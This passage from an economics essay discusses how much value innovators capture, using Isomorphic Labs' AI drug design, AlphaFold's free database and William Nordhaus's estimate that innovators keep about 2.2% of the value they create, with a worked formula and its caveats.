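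Isomorphic raises the same problem in its evidence, asking whether Britain's hospitals and regulators are ready for drugs designed with AI. It asks for clearer rules on how regulators should treat computer predictions of toxicity and binding. Faster approval to start a trial would help only a little. Isomorphic gives the average wait for commercial trials in Britain as 122 days, so eliminating it would save only about four months.

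Trials also fail about 90% of the time. At that rate, a company with ten independent candidates has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If better design doubled each candidate's chance to 20%, the company's chance would rise to 89%. That improvement would be very valuable, but the company would have to wait years to find out whether it had achieved it.

Copying has had little effect on Isomorphic's progress. Its rivals' programs could not have slowed its laboratory work, and keeping IsoDDE secret for another ten years would not shorten a clinical trial. Exclusivity could still increase Isomorphic's eventual reward if IsoDDE finds drugs for targets that competitors can't reach and Isomorphic patents them first.

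### How much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps

An innovation can be valuable even if it gives its owner only a small edge. Isomorphic Labs says that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the free database of AlphaFold predictions. Their work may benefit many more people, but DeepMind receives only a small part of that value.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, gives a well-known estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value their innovations create, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. Nordhaus used data on productivity, prices and profits for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than following individual inventions. When a new technology lowers costs, firms can pass the savings on through lower prices or keep them as extra profit, and he estimated how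 much they kept.

The result depends on two numbers. Innovators keep about 7% of the savings at first, and competition then erodes this extra profit by about 20% a year. A simplified version of the calculation, for a cost saving that lasts forever, gives the innovator's share as

α × *r* / (*r* + λ)

where α is the initial share, λ is the yearly rate of erosion and *r* is the rate at which people discount future income. With an illustrative discount rate of 9%, the share is 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or 2.2%.

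If the extra profit never eroded, λ would be zero and the innovator's share would rise to 7%. Permanent exclusivity would roughly triple the innovator's income in this version, but consumers would still get 93% of the value. Copying may account for more than the difference between 2.2% and 7%, since innovators may keep so little at first partly because they have to set low prices to discourage rivals from entering the market.

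Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate is an average for a whole economy, and shares for individual innovations could be far above or below it. The owner of a drug, for example, probably captures more than 2.2% of its value while the patent lasts. The productivity data also include gains from publicly funded science and better management, which no innovator could have charged for. Nordhaus also had to choose a level of normal profit before he could measure the extra profit, and a different choice would change the result.

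His percentage also doesn't apply to contests, where one side gains what another loses. Medallion's profits come largely from other traders, so the fund may earn more than its trading is worth to society. The Allied codebreakers gained because Germany lost ships and battles. In such contests, owners can have a large edge even when society gains little. By contrast, DeepMind's free release of AlphaFold 2 greatly benefited the public but gave the company little advantage over its rivals.
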